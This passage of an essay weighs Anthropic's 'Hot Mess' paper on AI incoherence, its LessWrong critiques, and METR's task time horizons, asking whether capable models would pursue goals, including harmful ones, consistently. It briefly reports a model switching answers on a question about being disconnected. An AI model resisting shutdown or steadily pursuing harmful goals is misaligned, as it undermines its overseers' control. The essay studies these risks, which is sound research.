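In the experiments, incoherence rose with the number of reasoning tokens models used and actions they took. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, but even among answers to the same question, those longer than the median were more incoherent, though about as accurate as the shorter ones. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions and tended to be less coherent on the hardest, though that trend was noisy. Averaging several attempts by o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to the number of attempts.

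The example of the two models illustrates the main objection, which the LessWrong user RobertM makes in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can be very high in a model that rarely errs. RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, and asks why its "incoherence" should reassure anyone that it won't pursue harmful goals. A rock is perfectly coherent by the same measure. Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, replies that such a model would put us in a much better position, and that he trusts simple measurements more than thought experiments to predict how very capable systems will fail.

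RobertM is right about what the word suggests, but a fall in total error probably doesn't explain the difference between the longer and shorter answers, because their accuracy was similar. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers an explanation that fits this comparison, which is that a long chain of plausible reasoning may be able to justify more of the available answers than a short one. The extra variation would then come from the questions and would reveal little about the models. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but objects to treating incoherence as one thing, because failures with different causes need different remedies.

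For unity over time, it matters more that the runs are separate. One run can't remember another, so 30 different answers are more like the answers of 30 people who have never met than those of one person changing her mind. The paper's most striking example is a question about being disconnected, on which Sonnet 4 switched between two answers in almost every sample. The researchers chose this question because its answers were among the most variable in the data. It also concerns what a model says, which may differ from what it would do. The example suggests that this model had no stable preference on this question, but a run that gave either answer might have gone on to act on it consistently.

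Another experiment comes closer to testing unity within a run. The researchers trained small networks, with between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. They then let each network follow its own outputs for 2,048 steps. Larger networks reduced bias much faster than variance, which means they learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. This was a toy problem, but it shows that the ability to form a definite aim and the ability to pursue it steadily can develop at different rates.

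### What a long time horizon measures

A reader commenting on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* asks how models could be getting less coherent while the industry competes to do well on METR's measure of long tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and said its tasks couldn't reliably measure longer horizons.

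The two findings are compatible because a time horizon depends on how often a model succeeds, while incoherence describes its errors. Models can fail less often each year even as their failures become more varied.

A long horizon is evidence of some coherence. If a 16-hour task consisted of 64 steps of 15 minutes each, and one uncorrected mistake ruined it, a model would have to get each step right about 98.9% of the time to succeed half the time (0.989^64 ≈ 0.5). A model that kept undoing its own work couldn't do this. A model that can detect and correct its mistakes can succeed with less accuracy at each step, but it has to keep track of its goal.

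The horizon still doesn't show unity over time. The 16 hours are how long the tasks take a human, and the model may need much less time. Some long tasks can also be done one step at a time, without a plan for the whole. A programmer can often find the next thing to fix by running the tests and reading the error message, and so can a model that has no view of the whole project. And a model could complete a hundred 16-hour tasks without any decision in one task depending on a decision in another.

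A more direct test would be to change something halfway through, as with the builder's misplaced pipe. A customer could drop a requirement that several of the looped agent's earlier choices depended on, and see whether the agent goes back to revise them.
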